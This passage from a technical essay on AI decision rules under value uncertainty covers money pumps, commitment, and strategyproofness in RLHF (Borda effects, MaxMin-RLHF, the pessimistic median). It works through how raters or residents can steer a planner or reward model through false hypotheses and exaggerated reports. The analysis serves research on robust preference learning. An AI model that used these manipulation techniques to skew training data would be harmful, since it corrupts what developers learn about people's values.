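Quantiles, CVaR and the exponential smooth rule fail in both rows. One of their examples shows why the mean fails in the first row. A process earns 1 point per step and continues to the next step with an unknown probability x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Averaged over x, the process is worth 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Dynamic programming would require this to equal 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386, where one ½ is the discount and the other is the average of x, but that is only about 1.347. The calculation ignores the fact that a process that has survived one step probably has a high x.

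An agent that maximises the mean can solve this problem by including its current beliefs in the description of the state, so its difficulty is computational rather than one of inconsistency. Benyamine and colleagues suggest that larger states might also help with other rules. Alternatively, they suggest that an agent could apply its rule afresh at each step, though the resulting criteria are harder to interpret.

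Their theorem assumes that the rewards are known, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that knows what its actions will do but is unsure what people value. If such an agent learns nothing as it acts, it can maximise the posterior mean with ordinary dynamic programming on the averaged reward function. Maximising the worst case is harder, because Benyamine and colleagues assume that the unknown probabilities in different states are independent, but one value hypothesis determines the rewards in every state. Dynamic programming would have to use the worst reward for each state separately, as in the cell-by-cell method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried on their robot.

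### How much commitment helps

An agent that can commit to a policy for the whole series of choices is safe from the money pump. If one policy scores higher than another under every hypothesis, it also has a higher mean, lowest score, quantile, CVaR and smooth value. An agent that ranks complete policies by any of these rules will therefore never choose an avoidable sure loss. The maxmin planner would give the contractor half a point for the coin toss, commit to the result and refuse the second offer. It would end with 4.5 points, more than the lawn's 4. Armstrong used the same idea when he had his median maximiser choose one policy for its whole life.

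The money pump therefore shows that a cautious agent shouldn't reapply its rule at every step without looking ahead, but it doesn't show that caution about values is a mistake. This distinction matters more for software than for people, because a designer can program an agent to calculate a policy once and follow it, while a person may break a resolution.

Commitment, though, requires the agent to work out in advance what it would do in every situation. With ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and with four actions available for each, there are 4 to the power of 1,024 plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian can wait to see what happens and calculate only the best response to that. A committed agent also has to accept the sunk-cost objection, because its choice between the same two remaining options can depend on possibilities it has since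 ruled out.

The greater difficulty for an agent that serves people is that it can't foresee everything it will learn about them. If the residents propose a use for the plot that the planner never considered, its policy contains no response. The planner could replace its policy only when a new one is better under every hypothesis it still considers possible. No series of such changes can produce a worse result than the original policy under any of those hypotheses, so the contractor can't exploit the planner. But the planner would also ignore strong, unexpected evidence for the reading garden as long as the play hypothesis remained possible. To respond to that evidence, it has to use probabilities again when deciding whether to change its policy, and if it is cautious about values, it may again abandon plans it had good reason to make.

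## Whether people or extreme hypotheses can steer the agent

The contractor profited by offering the planner trades. Someone who wants a particular result in the garden could instead try to change what the planner believes about the residents' values, by getting it to consider a new hypothesis or by lying in a survey. Some rules make this much easier than others.

Suppose an action scores 5 under every hypothesis in the posterior, and doing nothing scores 0. The planner then adds a hypothesis with probability p, under which the action causes a loss of L points. The table shows how large L must be before the planner abandons the action.

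| Rule | p = one in a million | p = 0.1% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 5 million | 4,995 | 11.7 |
| CVaR at 40% | 2 million | 1,995 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smooth, β = 10 | 129 | 60 | 6.5 |
| 25% quantile | No loss is enough | No loss is enough | Any loss |
| Maxmin | Any loss | Any loss | Any loss |

Under the mean, a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, which is the fanaticism problem again. Under a quantile rule, a new hypothesis matters only if it has enough probability to shift the quantile, regardless of the size of the loss. For the 25% quantile, the probability needed can be much less than 25% if other hypotheses already give the action a low score. In the garden, a new hypothesis that gives the paths and benches a very low score needs a probability of only 6.25% to lower their 25% quantile from 6 to −10, because "garden as it always was" already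 accounts for most of the bottom quarter.

The exponential smooth rule depends on the sum Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−sᵢ/β). The extreme hypothesis adds p·exp(L/β) to this sum. If the action scores zero under all the others, they add about 1 between them, so the extreme hypothesis begins to dominate when

L = β ln(1/p).

With β = 10 and p = 0.1%, this is about 69 points. Each further point of loss lowers the certainty equivalent by half a point at first, and soon by almost the whole point it would under maxmin. The planner in the table gives up slightly earlier, at 60 points, because it has only five points to gain.

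Making the hypothesis a thousand times less likely raises the threshold by only another 69 points. Someone using a one-in-a-million hypothesis therefore has to invent a loss of 129 points to stop a planner that uses this rule, but 5 million to stop one that uses the mean. Promising an enormous gain instead would have almost no effect, because the exponential rule gives very high scores little weight.

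Limiting the scores makes it harder for the new hypothesis to stop the action under the mean and exponential rules. If no loss can exceed 50 points, the hypothesis needs a probability of about 9% under the mean and about 0.27% under the exponential rule. Under maxmin, any probability above zero is still enough.

### A veto for whoever can add a hypothesis

Adding a hypothesis to a maxmin planner's set can lower an action's minimum score but never raise it. Suppose a resident gets the planner to consider the hypothesis that the old gate is a memorial nobody should touch, so that mending it would score −1. The planner then does nothing, even if the hypothesis is very improbable, because maxmin ignores probabilities. Anyone who can add a hypothesis to the set can veto any action this way.

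If the planner has to choose one of the four actions, that person can force a particular choice as well as veto actions. A hypothesis that gives the festival ground 0 and the other three actions −40 leaves the festival ground with the highest minimum, −30, so the planner builds it. If the planner may also do nothing, and doing nothing scores 0 under every hypothesis, the same hypothesis leads the planner to do nothing, because every action's minimum is below 0. A fixed default therefore limits the manipulator to a veto, but if several hundred residents each have a veto, the planner will rarely do anything.

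Dropping every hypothesis below 1% removes the easy veto but gives people another way to manipulate the planner. Someone who dislikes the old garden could persuade the planner to divide "garden as it always was" into 25 versions that differ only in which flower bed matters most. Each version would have a probability of 0.8%, so the planner would drop them all. Splitting a hypothesis this way doesn't change the choice under the other rules.

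### Exaggerated reports

Suppose five residents tell the planner how many festival days they would like each year, and their honest answers are 0, 4, 6, 10 and 20. The mean is 8. The resident who wants 10 can raise the mean to 10 by reporting 20 instead, but the median stays at 6. That resident can move the median only by reporting a number below 6, which would push it further from 10.

Maxmin rewards exaggeration too. If the planner assumes that each resident loses one point for every day above or below their ideal, maxmin selects 10 days, halfway between the lowest and highest answers. The resident who wants 20 days can get them by reporting 40.

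The economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are *strategyproof* in this setting, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*: each person has an ideal value, the peak, and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side. People report only their peaks. If a rule must also treat everyone alike and never choose a value when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, then with n people it must have the form

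median(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where the x's are the reported peaks and the a's are fixed votes, often called phantom voters, that the designer sets in advance.

With five residents there are four phantoms. Putting two at the bottom of the scale and two at the top gives the ordinary median. Putting all four at the bottom gives the lowest report, and moving one of them to the top gives the second-lowest. Any fixed quantile of people's ideal values is therefore as safe from exaggeration as the median, but the mean is not. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) also covers decisions about several quantities at once, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants for one quantity does not depend on the others.

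The guarantee fails when preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the resident who wants 20 festival days would rather have very few than a handful, because a short season brings noise without good bands. By reporting 0, that resident lowers the median from 6 to 4 and is better off.

Moulin's theorem also doesn't cover the median rule for choosing among actions, because that rule compares median *scores* and the options may not lie along a line. Suppose the five columns of the garden table are scores reported by five residents. With these scores, no single resident can get a better result from the median rule by lying. But if the resident who wants quiet had given the paths and benches 4 points instead of 6, the sport lover could have got the festival ground by reporting −100 for both the playing fields and the paths and benches. Under the mean, the resident who loves the old garden can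 get the planner to mend the gate just by giving it 100 points.

### Why pairwise comparisons reward lying

People who rate chatbot answers usually compare two at a time, so they can't report 40 or −100. They can still lie about which answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the incentive to the way a Bradley–Terry model fits pooled comparisons. Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who choose a over c, and let û be the learned values. If every pair appears equally often, the best fit satisfies, for each option a,

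Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

apart from a small term that stops the values growing without limit. Both sums run over all the other options. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it really gets. An option with a higher learned value has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. Ranking options by total wins is the Borda count.

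Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with three options:

| Share of raters | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Option 1 has the highest average value, 6, and beats each of the others 60% to 40%, for a total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Option 2 gets 0.4 against option 1 and 0.9 against option 3, for a total of 1.3, so the reward model ranks option 2 first.

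The largest group can change this by lying about two options it doesn't much want. If slightly more than a sixth of its members claim to prefer option 3 to option 2, option 2's total falls below 1.2 and option 1 comes first. Everyone in that group then gets 10 instead of 3. The lie raises average welfare here, but the learner can't distinguish it from a lie that lowers it. Scoring answers by a low quantile doesn't solve this problem, because the quantile comes from the same comparisons.

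*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests switching to rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always choose the option that wins every pairwise vote, if there is one. Such a rule would choose option 1 without anyone lying. Manipulation would still be possible, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a rule that uses no chance, lets at least three options win and allows people to rank the options in any order is strategyproof only if it always follows the same person.

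### One strategic labeller

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how strategic answers affect methods that learn a separate reward function for each rater, or *labeller*. They assume that a labeller values a response by multiplying each of its features by a personal weight and adding the results. A strategic labeller answers every comparison as though their weights were different.

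Suppose the features are detail and politeness. Answer A has half a point of each, and answer B has three quarters of a point of detail and no politeness. Labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about politeness. A is worth 1/2 to each of them, for a total of 1, while B is worth 3/4 to labeller 1 and nothing to labeller 2, so a method that maximises total welfare chooses A. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them. The apparent totals are then 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, so the method chooses B and labeller 1's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

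A single strategic labeller can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one such labeller can make a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten labellers each value one answer at 1, and an eleventh values it at 0. A second answer is worth 0.01 to the eleventh labeller and nothing to the others, but it has plenty of some feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh labeller claims to care enough about that feature to make the second answer appear to be worth slightly more than 10. The method then chooses the second answer, and total welfare falls from 10 to 0.01. The proof requires the other labellers' preferences to be weak enough that one person's strongest permitted claim can outweigh all of them together.

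Protecting the worst-off group does not remove the incentive. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort raters into groups with similar preferences and train a reward model for each group. At every training step, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model in that group's favour:

max over π of [ min over groups u of E[r_u] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ],

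where π is the language model, π_ref is the original one, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

The maxmin rule helps minorities when raters are honest. In a test with simulated raters, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the majority was ten times larger. A language model trained on that lopsided data beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Training with MaxMin-RLHF instead raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60%.

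But a group's size has no effect on its influence, so a few people who appear to be badly off can redirect the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with the same two answers. Labeller 1 again cares only about detail, while labeller 2 gives detail and politeness a weight of one half each. With honest reports, A's lowest value is 1/2 and B's is 3/8, so the method chooses A. If labeller 1 again pretends to dislike politeness, A's lowest value appears to be 0, and the method chooses B. The lie raises labeller 1's true value from 0.5 to 0.75, or to about 0.64 if the language model can mix the two answers.

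MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare reward levels across groups to find the worst-off one, but Bradley–Terry data don't give the groups' rewards the common zero needed for that comparison.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy with k labellers. They turn voting problems into training problems and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer worth 1, all share a second choice worth just under 1, and value everything else at almost nothing. A method that always follows one labeller averages about 0.1, while the shared second choice would average almost 1. More data doesn't avoid the problem, and neither does choosing at random, because a strategyproof random method must be a mixture of rules that follow one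 person and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

Some researchers therefore ask for less. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up strict strategyproofness and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Others would pay raters in ways that make honesty worthwhile, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) surveys several such schemes. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Their own method, the *pessimistic median*, has four steps:

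1. For each labeller, find the weights that best explain their comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the labeller is using.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's region and take the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value over that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

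The method thus uses a median to deal with disagreement among people and maxmin to deal with estimation error. Let d be the number of features, n the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Labeller i can gain at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

by misreporting, where c is a constant. The factor κᵢ is large if labeller i's comparisons leave some possible policy poorly covered. Labellers can't manipulate it, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on their answers. With four times as many comparisons, the possible gain halves. The method is only approximately strategyproof because an estimation error can reverse the sign of a median weight, and a labeller may gain by guarding against this.

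If everyone is honest, average welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

c · √(d ln(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as the number of labellers grows, but the second term grows. Doubling the number of labellers requires roughly four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant.

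The strategyproofness result assumes that the feature combinations a policy can achieve on average form a box, so that any level of one feature is compatible with any level of the others. The choice then splits into a separate vote on each feature. The system supplies as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative, so a labeller who wants more politeness cannot gain, and may lose, by claiming to want less.

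Real features often conflict, and a trade-off is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the system must choose between answers A and B, and three labellers have these weights:

| Labeller | Detail | Politeness | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.125 |

The median weights are 1 for detail and 0.6 for politeness, which make A worth 0.8 and B worth 0.75. If labeller 1 claims a weight of 2 for detail, the median for detail rises to 1.5 and B beats A by 1.125 to 1.05. Labeller 1 preferred B all along, so exaggeration again gets them the result they want.

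The first term of the welfare bound also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labellers grows. That is true if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in general. In the college-admissions example, suppose 80% of customers give mentions of the Pell Grant a weight of −1 and 20% give them +10. The average is +1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many customers take part. The method would leave out the grant, just as the Borda count did.

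### When honest answers are the best strategy

Ordinary preference learning can be strategyproof if the system chooses between options at random, with probabilities that follow the learned rewards. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that chooses this way between pairs of options. They assume that people value options by adding up weighted features, that labellers always pick the option they prefer, and that the training questions match those the model faces in use. Under these conditions, the model affects everyone's welfare as if each question were settled by drawing a labeller at random and following that person's choice. A labeller who lies about a question therefore only makes the answer they like less more likely.

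This is compatible with the Borda result, because the incentive to lie in that case came from picking the single option with the highest learned reward. If a model chose between options 2 and 3 in proportion to the votes, raters who falsely claimed to prefer option 3 would get option 3 more often.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is still no limit to the proportion of achievable welfare that following a random labeller can lose. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited in their four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 participants still did worse than they would have if the model had chosen by coin toss.

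Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. The solution gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. This protects people with strong minority preferences if the system has accurate information about those preferences. If it has to rely on what people report, they can get extra weight by exaggerating how much they stand to lose, as they can under MaxMin-RLHF.
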